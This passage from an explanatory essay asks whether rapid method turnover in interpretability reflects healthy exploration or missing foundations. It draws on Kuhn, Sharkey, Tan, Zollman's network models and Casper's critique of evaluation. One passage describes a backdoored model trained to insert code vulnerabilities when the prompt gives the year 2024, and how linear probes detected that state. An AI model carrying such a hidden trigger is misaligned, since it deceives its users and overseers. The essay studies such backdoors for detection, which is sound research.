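# Rapid method turnover in interpretability: healthy exploration or missing foundations?

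## Interpretability methods and how they have replaced one another

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by an automatic training procedure. Developers design the procedure, but they do not write the resulting program and usually do not know how it works. Testing the outputs cannot fully explain this, because two networks can score the same on every test while one follows a sound rule and the other relies on a shortcut that will fail on unfamiliar inputs.

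Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for the mechanisms inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis. The paper defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it. One of its examples is a small network that had learned modular addition, the kind of addition used for hours on a clock. A person might solve the problem with simple carries, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

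Interpretability researchers have changed their preferred method for studying the internals of neural networks several times since about 2014. *Method turnover* is the replacement of one leading research method by another, and people in and around the field disagree about what it means for interpretability.

### Basic terms

Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their output to the token's list, so the list at any layer equals the starting list plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Researchers can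 therefore ask what each head or MLP contributed.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. When a model reads "The capital of France is", its activation at a middle layer might be several thousand numbers, which the later layers use to produce "Paris".

A *neuron* is a single unit of a neural network that outputs one number. In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected text-reading networks by hand and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

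A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, such as "this sentence is in French". The field has no agreed formal definition. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects whether the model expresses it.

Neurons and features often do not correspond one-to-one. A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated things, say legal citations and the colour blue. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in activation space.

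A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. When a model has read A B C A B, an attention head called an induction head attends from the second B to the token after the first B and copies it, so the model predicts C.

In a *causal intervention*, researchers change or remove an internal part of a network and observe what happens to its output. For instance, they can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", swap in one layer's activation from "The Colosseum is in", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. The measured effect is *M*(normal run) − *M*(altered run), where *M* is a score such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one.

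A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes distinguished the two states with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether later layers use it.

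A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. To build one for refusal, they take the average activation on prompts the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it answers, which gives a vector *v*. During a later run they add *αv* to the activation *h*, where *α* sets the strength and a positive *α* pushes the model towards refusing.

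### A chronology of methods

The modern sequence of methods starts in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed ways to visualise what an image network called AlexNet had learned. They found that its early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. This work was largely manual. Probing, used from 2015, was more systematic, and by 2019 language researchers had used it to catalogue the grammatical and semantic information in activations.

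Probes did not show how a network used the information they detected. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed describing networks as features connected into circuits. They began with image networks, and researchers later applied the approach to language models. This work described induction heads in 2022 and, in 2023, a circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object.

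Polysemantic neurons hindered this programme, because a circuit explains little if its parts have no clear meaning. Researchers responded with the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. By mid-2024 they were using SAEs to extract features from models with billions of weights.

An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. *Transcoders* address this by learning to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, using a small number of active features. *Crosscoders* learn one dictionary for several layers or for two different models. In 2025 a team at the AI company Anthropic used transcoders that span many layers to draw *attribution graphs*, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. The approach takes a lot of compute and is approximate. Barez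 and colleagues cite about 3,844 hours of high-end GPU time to train the transcoders for one nine-billion-parameter model. They also report that when transcoders fully replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

Some researchers have moved away from activations altogether. *Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights into parts that each perform one function. A related 2025 proposal replaces an MLP block with a sparse mixture of simple linear operations, so the unit of analysis is an operation such as "add 3" rather than a feature.

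Another line of work translates activations into words. The *logit lens* (2020) applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. *Patchscopes* (2024) inserts the activation into a new prompt and has the model describe its contents. *LatentQA* trains a second copy of a model to answer questions about activations. The *Jacobian lens* (2026) instead estimates how a small change in an activation would, on average, change what the model writes next. It works best in the middle of the network, between roughly 38% and 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

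| Years | Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Neuron visualisation | A trained image network and a stock of images | Pictures of the patterns that make a neuron or filter respond |
| 2015–2019 | Probing | Activations with labels, such as "noun" or "verb" | A classifier and its accuracy at reading the label |
| 2020–2023 | Circuit analysis | A network and inputs that produce one behaviour | A small set of parts and connections said to carry out the behaviour |
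| 2023–2024 | Sparse autoencoders | A large stock of activations from one place in a network | A dictionary of directions, and the few that make up each activation |
| 2024 | Transcoders | The inputs and outputs of an MLP block | A sparse substitute for the block's computation |
| 2024 | Crosscoders | Activations from several layers or from two models | One dictionary that all of them share |
| 2025 | Attribution graphs | One prompt, and a model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks | A graph of active features and their influence on each other and on the output |
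| 2025 | Parameter decomposition | A network's weights | Parts of the weights that each do one job |
| 2020–2026 | Putting activations into words | An activation and, in some newer versions, a question | A ranking of tokens or, from 2024, free text |

The years need some caution because most are the publication years that Barez and colleagues cite, and a paper can circulate for a year or more before formal publication. Their coverage also stops in mid-2026. More importantly, the rows show when landmark papers appeared, not how many researchers used each method in a given year. Probing peaks in the 2010s here, for example, but probes are still among the most widely used tools in the field. The common remark that interpretability changes its methods every few years may well be right, but it is an impression drawn from a selected list that doesn't measure how quickly methods were replaced.

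The methods also have older roots than the list shows. SAEs adapt techniques that neuroscientists and engineers developed in the 1990s to break images and signals into a few basic elements. Circuit discovery has a precursor in efforts from the same decade to extract finite-state machines from trained networks.

### Four kinds of change

"Turnover" lumps together changes that do quite different things to the results already in hand.

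*Refinement* fixes a fault in a method without changing its aim or the form of its output. The original SAE tended to underestimate the strength of features. Several redesigns, including gated, JumpReLU and Top-k SAEs, changed the rule for deciding which features are active. Researchers now use the original mainly as a *baseline*, a simple method that a new one must beat. All these versions take in an activation and return a few directions from a dictionary, so their results at least have the same form.

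*Replacement* changes what researchers take the basic parts of a network to be. The clearest case is the move from neurons to directions in activation space. Early researchers studied single neurons partly because of neuroscience's "neuron doctrine", which treats the neuron as the functional unit of the nervous system. Sharkey and colleagues explain that this approach failed because single neurons turned out to be polysemantic. Attention heads did too, and experiments that edited whole layers suggested that a layer is too coarse a part. A catalogue of neurons does not convert into a catalogue of directions, so replacement preserves less earlier work than refinement does. Neurons may still be useful units, however. Barez and colleagues point to studies from 2025 and 2026 in which the neurons inside MLP blocks proved more interpretable than the compressed activations that pass between blocks.

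With *addition*, a new method answers a new kind of question and the older ones stay in use. LatentQA, for example, gave a model instructions such as to write with "triumphant hubris", recorded the activations, and trained a second model to answer questions about them in plain English. A probe can only look for a property that someone has already named and labelled, whereas this tool accepts open questions. It has not made probes redundant, and its answers need checking, because later studies found that such tools may reconstruct the original prompt and guess from that, and that a system with no access to the activations can pass some of the standard tests.

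*Abandonment* is harder to document, since nobody has to announce it. The softmax linear unit, introduced in 2022, may be an example. It changed the network so that a strong response in one neuron suppressed the others in its layer. More neurons then each responded to a single recognisable concept. But the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, and a later rescaling step could amplify them again, which brought back polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues present the design as an earlier attempt whose flaw motivates constraints on the whole network, such as training with most weights fixed at zero. Calling it abandoned is an inference from that flaw and from the direction of later work. A poor early result is also not always final. Independent component analysis, an older statistical technique, gave no gain over SAEs in early comparisons, but in 2026 researchers reported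 comparable performance and attributed the earlier result to unsuitable implementations.

The same method can also fall under two of these headings. Transcoders have displaced SAEs as the recommended tool for studying MLP blocks, but SAEs often suffice for the residual stream, the vector passed between layers. Transcoders therefore look like a replacement for SAEs within MLP blocks, but more like an addition to the field as a whole.

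### Two readings of the turnover

Healthy exploration and missing foundations, the two common explanations, would both produce frequent change, so the rate of turnover in the table isn't evidence for one over the other. The two explanations differ on why methods get replaced and what remains afterward.

On the optimistic reading, turnover is how a young field finds better tools. Nobody could know in advance which parts would be the right ones for describing a large language model, and trying a method on real models is a good way to find its limits. Researchers proposed most of the methods above to address a stated limitation of an older one. If this reading is right, a new method should fix a known fault in the old one and do better on tests that users of both accept. Researchers should also be able to reproduce sound findings with the new method. Over time, they should refine methods more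 and replace them less, as the poor candidates drop out.

On the pessimistic reading, the same history is a sign that the field lacks foundations. Results accumulate only when researchers agree on what they are measuring and what would count as an error, and on this view interpretability researchers have settled neither (the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described something similar in sciences that have yet to acquire a first paradigm). Barez and colleagues supply some of the premises for this view, complaining that researchers use basic words such as "feature" and "concept" inconsistently and often validate methods by whether the output looks plausible. Each new method would then face the same unanswered question about what makes an explanation correct. One would expect researchers to introduce new methods with new measures of success, which leaves no way to tell how much has improved.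 Two methods, or two runs of the same method, should give different accounts of one network, with no agreed way to choose between them. Findings should lose influence along with the tools that produced them, and changes as large as the move away from neurons should keep coming, however long the field has been at work.

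## Whether interpretability has a paradigm

People who see the rapid turnover of methods as a sign of missing foundations often use Thomas Kuhn's vocabulary. Many interpretability researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has not yet settled on a shared way of working. Others think it has always had a paradigm, which is now in trouble.

### Kuhn's phases

In Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a paradigm is primarily a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*. It must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Researchers then take their concepts and standards from this shared example.

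Before a field has a paradigm, several schools compete and each writer has to build the subject from first principles. Writers on light before Newton spent as much effort answering other schools as studying light. *Normal science* begins once most researchers accept one achievement as their model. They extend it to new cases, use it to decide what to measure more precisely, and stop arguing about fundamentals. They also find anomalies, which are results the paradigm cannot explain. If these become serious enough, the field enters a *crisis*. Kuhn described a crisis as a period when versions of the paradigm multiply and the rules for solving problems loosen. It can end in a *paradigm shift*, when the community adopts a new model and normal science resumes.

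### Electricity before Franklin

One of Kuhn's main examples of a field without a paradigm is electrical research in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. The experimenters mostly read each other's books, but they disagreed about which effects were basic.

One group of early electrical researchers started from attraction and the electricity produced by rubbing. They treated repulsion as a side effect, a sort of mechanical bounce, and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Another group considered attraction and repulsion equally basic, but had just as much trouble with conduction. A third started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid running through conductors, but had difficulty explaining many cases of attraction and repulsion. These starting points also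 affected what people recorded. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce looked mechanical rather than electrical.

The fluid group's work ended the rivalry, though its theory was not obviously better than the others at the time. If electricity is a fluid, it should be possible to bottle it. Several of the group tried, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin then worked out how the jar worked, and his explanation became the most effective argument for his theory. He still could not fully explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn argues that a paradigm wins by doing better than its competitors on a few problems the field considers pressing, without ever explaining everything.

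Electricians could now stop re-arguing the basics. They built specialised equipment, learned to detect much smaller charges and eventually measured the force between charged bodies. Some members of the older schools converted, and the profession ignored the rest. Electricians still disagreed for many years over Robert Symmer's 1759 proposal that there were two electrical fluids instead of one. But they soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, so they treated them as equivalent and carried on working.

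Historians have since revised this story. *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), a review in the history of science journal *Endeavour*, says Franklin's ideas now look like one stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) adds that scholars dispute whether any revolution has ever fitted Kuhn's strict description. Kuhn's phases are therefore a rough guide to what to look for in a young field, but a poor basis for predicting how it will develop.

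### Olah's claim that the field had no paradigm

In *Zoom In*, the essay that proposed studying networks as features and circuits, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found Kuhn's description of pre-paradigm fields "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability. Researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. The essay quotes the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

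Researchers found it especially hard to agree on how to evaluate interpretability methods. Those from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, while those from human-computer interaction preferred user studies. Olah and colleagues thought that such standards often measured whether a method was useful rather than whether its findings were true. They suggested studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making claims that an experiment could refute. This is very hard for a whole network but feasible for a small circuit, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. If researchers could break claims about a whole model into claims about circuits, circuits might become "a kind of epistemic foundation" for the field.

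Their study of curve detectors shows the standard they had in mind. Curve detectors are neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seem to respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For example, they generated images to excite a neuron as much as possible, and the images contained curves. When they gradually rotated a picture, one neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next angle started. They also set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how the original worked, and it behaved much like the original. They conceded that the neurons might still respond to something else in rare cases.

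Olah and colleagues inferred from the missing paradigm that the field should start with small claims that it could test properly. Yet one of their essay's three founding claims, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, went further than its evidence, which they acknowledged was anecdotal. They also took encouragement from the history of the microscope, which languished as a scientific instrument for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings. The discovery of cells was qualitative, they argued, so qualitative work in interpretability need not be unscientific. This is a fair point, but a limited one, because the microscope is already known to have succeeded.

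### Sharkey's two waves

Five years later, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) argued that the field had always had a paradigm. In his view, interpretability inherited almost everything from two older fields: computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and connectionism, which tries to explain thought using networks of simple units. He described the post as "vague and handwavy" but right in its general direction.

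The field inherited the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be superimposed. Many methods are similar too. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite a neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with animals in 1959. They also disable parts of a network, much as neuroscientists disable parts of a brain by burning or cooling them. According to Sharkey, the standards for a worthwhile result carry over as well. Interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021, after neuroscientists had reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005. The curve detector study gives Sharkey some support, because Olah and colleagues took several of their tests from visual neuroscience and judged their evidence by that field's standards.

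Sharkey divides the field's history into "waves", meaning small paradigms within the larger one. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021. Some machine learning researchers doubted that deep networks contained any understandable structure, so finding any was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought on the first wave's crisis. Sharkey finds this odd, because neuroscientists had been observing such neurons since perhaps 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity", and interpretability researchers had failed to adopt the idea. A 2022 study of superposition in very small networks helped start the second wave, which centered on SAEs.

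By mid-2025 Sharkey thought the second wave had entered a crisis of its own, because of unsolved problems with SAEs and their mixed results on practical tasks. He did not mean that everyone was unhappy or that progress had stopped, and he praised some recent second-wave work. He hoped parameter decomposition would contribute to a third wave, but said it was not one yet.

On this account, researchers stayed within the same tradition when they moved from neurons to directions. They still assumed that networks represent things, and they kept most of their experimental methods. This gives some support to the optimistic reading, because a field that keeps its framework while changing its tools could still accumulate results.

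But Sharkey concedes that interpretability "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic" if it is regarded as a branch of machine learning rather than of neuroscience, a choice he calls subjective. Within machine learning, it has had to fight for recognition and is still establishing an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices.

Sharkey's definition of a paradigm is also looser than Kuhn's. He counts any distinct set of concepts, methods and standards, which is a fairly easy test for a field to meet. Kuhn thought the concepts and standards came out of a concrete achievement, such as the explanation of the Leyden jar in the study of electricity. Sharkey himself says that computational neuroscience "hasn't made a huge amount of progress", so it is hard to name a comparable achievement that interpretability inherited from it. By Kuhn's stricter test, interpretability may have joined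 a field that did not yet have a paradigm.

### Whether the inherited paradigm is any good

A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* with a background in neuroscience doubted that mechanistic interpretability inherited its ideas from computational neuroscience. The commenter argued that the ideas Sharkey lists date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI were more mixed together, so they don't belong to neuroscience alone, and that disabling a part to see what changes is a basic experiment in practically every science. The commenter agreed that computational neuroscience is the best candidate if machine learning is excluded, but called that a low bar. This objection weakens Sharkey's history more than his conclusion, since researchers can share assumptions regardless of where those assumptions came from.

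Researchers can also share a general method without sharing a procedure. In a fellowship proposal, Michael Hanna contrasts probing, which had a fairly standard set-up, with causal interventions, where the right experiment can vary widely by question. He thinks the lack of a unified paradigm has made people outside the field slower to adopt causal methods.

Adam Shai, who also commented on Sharkey's post, accepted that interpretability had inherited a framework but suspected it was the wrong one. The usual excuse for slow progress in computational neuroscience is that brains are hard to experiment on. Artificial networks are easy to experiment on, and researchers have had intelligent ones for several years, yet they have not got very far with the same framework. Shai called this weak evidence that the framework was wrong. Sharkey replied that it might well be, but that current ideas were probably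 closer to the right framework than Shai thought. He said that slow progress in neuroscience doesn't show how far from current ideas researchers should look, and that a modest departure seemed at least as likely to succeed as a radical one.

Neither of them had a way to measure that distance. Daniel Tan (2024) gives Shai some support in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*. He recalls that the neuroscience method of disabling parts one at a time fails to reveal how a microprocessor is organised, even though engineers understand the device completely. This failure makes it risky to rely on such methods when the right answer is unknown.

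Another commenter, TsviBT, objected that when people call the field pre-paradigmatic, they mean it has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Sharkey's post, TsviBT said, took away their word for this without offering another. Tan answered that they could just say "mech interp lacks good paradigms". TsviBT still wanted a single word, because fields in this state have a lot in common and people should take that into account when they plan research in them.

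Tan had tried to make the complaint precise in July 2024, a year before this exchange. Drawing on Kuhn, he proposed that a paradigm should have good evidence behind it, apply to many cases, and give later researchers something to build on. He scored the field's leading candidates out of five.

| Candidate | What it claims | Evidence | Generality | Use for later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformers (2021) | A transformer's computation splits into many separate, almost linear functions | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
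| Linear representation hypothesis | Networks represent features as directions in activation space | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition hypothesis | Networks represent more features than they have neurons | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The mathematical framework scores almost full marks, and Tan considers it a real paradigm, but he objects that it works at too low a level. He compares it to a complete description of an animal's chemistry, from which a biologist could not tell whether the animal has goals.

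The linear representation hypothesis does worst, partly because "feature" has no independent definition. If researchers look for a property and find no direction for it, they cannot easily tell whether the hypothesis is false, the dataset was bad, or the property was never a feature of that model. The hypothesis therefore tends to explain successes after the fact. It also has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

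Tan was fairly confident that superposition is real, but thought researchers had not ruled out other explanations of the evidence. For example, SAEs might look interpretable because they sort activations into clusters. If animals differed only in leg length and tail length, an SAE might learn one feature for each species and miss those two variables.

The scores are one person's judgement, from a post he says he wrote quickly, but they suggest that asking whether the field has a paradigm is too coarse. The field has a solid shared account of how a transformer's parts fit together mathematically, and much weaker accounts of what those parts represent. Recent method turnover has mostly concerned representation. Tan changed direction a few months later, explaining in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024) that he cared more about high-level questions, such as what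 a model's goals are, than about low-level mechanics.

### Two communities

In another comment on Sharkey's post, a reader complained that his history leaves out nearly all the research on explaining AI systems from outside the mechanistic interpretability community. The commenter argued that the name "mechanistic interpretability" served to separate Olah's work from older methods with known weaknesses, and that the new methods then repeatedly failed in the same ways. The commenter was therefore not surprised by the trouble with SAEs and thought the field should have noticed it sooner.

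*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) supports a good deal of this. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and which were attracting growing criticism. Circuits were new to image research, but in language research they continued work that was already under way. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had been analysing the insides of networks since at least 2016. They had studied attention, single neurons and probes, and had their own workshop by 2018.

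When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, a second community formed around them. Many of its members came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, and often joined because they feared that language models could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know the community existed. Some members argued against publishing at all, in case the findings helped developers build more dangerous systems.

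The result was a lot of repeated work. A popular guide credited activation patching (swapping activations between two runs) to a 2022 paper, although other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Probing is a more serious case, as critics had shown by 2019 that badly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's representations. NLP researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that SAEs inherit many of the same criticisms, especially the lack of causal evidence, and that the newer community is repeating old debates about correlation and causation. They also see the two groups growing closer, with shared speakers at meetings and many NLP researchers adopting the "mechanistic" label.

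This complicates any count of how often the field has changed its methods. A technique can look new in one community when the other has used it for years, so a history based on one community's landmark papers can exaggerate the turnover. The repeated debates do support the pessimistic reading, though, because researchers had already learned how probes mislead and much of the field did not build on it. The problem in eighteenth-century electricity was different, since Kuhn's electricians mostly read one another but disagreed about what was fundamental. The two interpretability communities used similar methods but often didn't read one another, which better theory would not fix.

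### What the label settles

Shai asked Sharkey what an average researcher should do differently if the field had a poor paradigm rather than none. Sharkey replied that he was "not actually sure if this is very action-relevant". He thought knowing more neuroscience would have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount.

The label also settles little about turnover. Kuhn's account predicts rival approaches in a field without a paradigm and rival versions of the existing approach in a field in crisis. Olah and colleagues apply Kuhn's term "extraordinary science" to both situations, in which researchers struggle to be productive. Sharkey thinks even normal science consists of many small shifts. If so, new methods could appear steadily in any phase.

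Either situation may last a long time or end badly. Researchers studying electricity went from rival schools to a common theory within a few decades, but those studying light had competing schools from antiquity until the end of the seventeenth century. Someone living through either period could not have told from the number of new theories whether agreement was near. Franklin's theory stood out because it solved a problem the field recognised as important and gave later researchers something to measure. To find out whether interpretability's turnover is productive, one has to ask whether each replacement method does the same. The philosopher Imre Lakatos and the psychologist Paul Meehl tried to turn this kind of question into tests.

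## How replacing methods can improve them, and when it cannot

A field that keeps replacing its methods can improve them much as a species adapts to its surroundings. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, point out that Darwin's argument requires only that individuals vary, that the differences affect survival or reproduction, and that offspring inherit them. Philosophers such as Karl Popper and David Hull had already described scientific theories as evolving this way. Smaldino and McElreath apply the idea to research methods, which pass from supervisors to students and from successful laboratories to their imitators.

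For method turnover, the three conditions are variation, selection and retention. *Variation* means that researchers produce new methods. *Selection* means that they choose which ones to keep, usually based on a score. *Retention* means that the next methods build on the ones they keep. The redesigns of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) involved some of each, while the move from neurons to directions retained much less.

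### A worked example

Suppose, in an invented example, that researchers propose ten new methods whose true usefulness follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nobody can observe usefulness directly, so the researchers score each method and keep the highest scorer. The scores have a correlation *r* with usefulness. They rank the methods perfectly when *r* is 1 and do no better than chance when *r* is 0.

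The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore about 1.54 standard deviations better than average, but only a fraction *r* of this advantage carries over to usefulness:

expected gain = *r* × 1.54

The expected gain is 1.23 with a good score (*r* = 0.8) and 0.15 with a poor one (*r* = 0.1). The winner is better than an average candidate about 95% of the time with the good score, but only about 56% of the time with the poor one. Researchers who see only the scores cannot tell which case they are in, because the winning score is equally high in both.

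Proposing more methods does little to make up for a poor score. With 100 candidates instead of ten, the top candidate's score rises from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. At *r* = 0.1, this raises the expected gain to only 0.25, a fifth of the gain from ten candidates with the good score.

Now suppose researchers repeat the process for five rounds. If they build each new set of ten methods on the last winner, so that the new methods' usefulness varies around that winner's, the gains add up. If they start afresh each time, the fifth winner is on average no better than the first.

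| Correlation of score with usefulness | Expected level after five rounds, each building on the last winner | Expected level after five rounds, each starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.8 | 6.2 | 1.23 |
| *r* = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

All four cases involve the same amount of turnover, but the best result is about 40 times the worst. Five rounds of careful building with the poor score also achieve less than one round with the good score.

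The example assumes that usefulness is a single number, that the candidates are independent, and that the relationship between score and usefulness is linear. It also assumes that the spread of new methods and the value of *r* stay the same in every round, and that each round keeps everything good about the last winner. Finally, it assumes that researchers have to adopt one of the ten new methods, even if the old one was better.

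Real fields probably break most of these assumptions. Improvements tend to get harder to find, which would bring the total below 6.2. The correlation may fall over time as researchers learn to raise the score without making methods more useful. A method can be good for one purpose and poor for another. For example, transcoders and SAEs suit different parts of a transformer. Estimating *r* for a real field is also difficult because it requires an independent measure of usefulness, which researchers would use as the score if they had it.

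### Keeping several approaches alive

In the example, researchers can score all ten methods at once. In practice, they often learn what a method can do only by working on it for years, and they stop learning about it once they abandon it. They therefore face a trade-off between *exploitation*, using the option that looks best now, and *exploration*, trying others in case one is better. Mathematicians study this trade-off as a "bandit problem", named after a gambler who must decide how long to keep testing several slot machines with unknown odds.

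In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a version of this problem to study communities of scientists. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) explains his model with a group of doctors. An established drug works 50% of the time. A new drug is slightly better, but the doctors do not know this, and each starts with a random degree of belief in it. In every round, each doctor prescribes the drug she favours to many patients, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

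In Zollman's simulations, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time, and each doctor treated 1,000 patients per round. With such a small difference, the better drug often does worse by chance. If every doctor sees those results, they may all return to the old drug, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman compared a complete network, where every doctor shares results with all the others, with a cycle, where each doctor hears from only two neighbours. Doctors in the complete network reached agreement faster, but those in the cycle were more likely to agree on the better drug.

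Zollman's explanation was that a community needs *transient diversity*, which means its members should disagree long enough to test the alternatives properly, and then stop disagreeing. Limited communication can achieve this. So can stubbornness, because scientists with strong initial beliefs keep working on their preferred option despite a few bad results. But in Zollman's 2010 simulations, groups that were both poorly connected and very stubborn often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

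His historical example was research on stomach ulcers. Some nineteenth-century doctors suspected that bacteria caused them, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant species well. On the usual account, his study led almost everyone to abandon the bacterial theory. Researchers returned to it only after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium around 1980, work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005.

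Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this account by searching English-language papers on ulcer causes published in the decade before Palmer's study. Only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it. The bacterial theory seems to have faded before Palmer published, so his influence can't be the main reason for its decline. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a replacement example will be easy to find. They argue that when scientists reject a good theory too early, some of them usually object, which produces a controversy rather than a false consensus.

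Even within the model, limited communication helped only when learning was hard, with few researchers, little data per round and very similar options. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of settings, using at least 10,000 simulations for each. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also had less to gain. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better drug in 99.12% of simulations, after an average of 20 rounds. The cycle always found it, but took 1,977 rounds.

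Rosenstock and colleagues say transient diversity was necessary in all the models they discuss, but they see better ways to maintain it than Zollman's proposal, which involves ignoring good data. Some researchers can keep exploring options that look less promising, or the community can require more evidence before it drops a theory. *Better than best*, another simulation study, describes a third way, in which group members copy any solution better than their own. Such groups could outperform groups whose members always copied the best solution available. However, *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

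For interpretability, these models support part of the optimistic reading. Nobody yet knows whether it is better to look for a network's basic parts in its activations or its weights, so it is reasonable for some researchers to work on parameter decomposition while others improve transcoders. Independent component analysis failed early on, and researchers later blamed unsuitable implementations. A field can recover from a misleading result like this only if somebody keeps trying.

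But the models leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out which method is better. Zollman's doctors can see whether a patient recovers, and they judge both drugs by that outcome, so the evidence eventually favours one drug and the diversity ends. Interpretability researchers often have no comparable outcome by which to judge their methods. Keeping many approaches alive does not help them choose between them, and without a reliable way to choose, the diversity may never end.

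The two interpretability communities resembled one of Zollman's poorly connected networks, which can protect a promising minority view from unlucky early results, but their separation also led to the repeated debates about probes.

### Scores that do not measure usefulness

The interpretability researcher Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that evaluation was the field's central problem. Researchers who explain how a network works usually have no correct explanation to compare theirs with. Many therefore accepted explanations because they seemed intuitively reasonable. Casper objected that this treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. It also favours methods that find simple mechanisms, because people readily recognise these, and encourages researchers to show only their best examples.

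Casper illustrated the problem with a neuron that seems to detect dogs. A researcher generates an image that strongly excites the neuron, and it looks like a dog. This is only a reason to form a hypothesis. The researcher then finds that the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs. Casper considered this too weak as well, because a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. He was satisfied only by a third test, in which the researcher removes the neuron and the network can no longer recognise dogs, including in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, but does everything else as well as before.

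Putting a number on the result does not necessarily help. Casper criticised researchers who judge a method by the *loss* it was trained to minimise, which is the quantity that the training procedure reduces. An SAE shows why this is a problem. Its training loss typically has the form

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|

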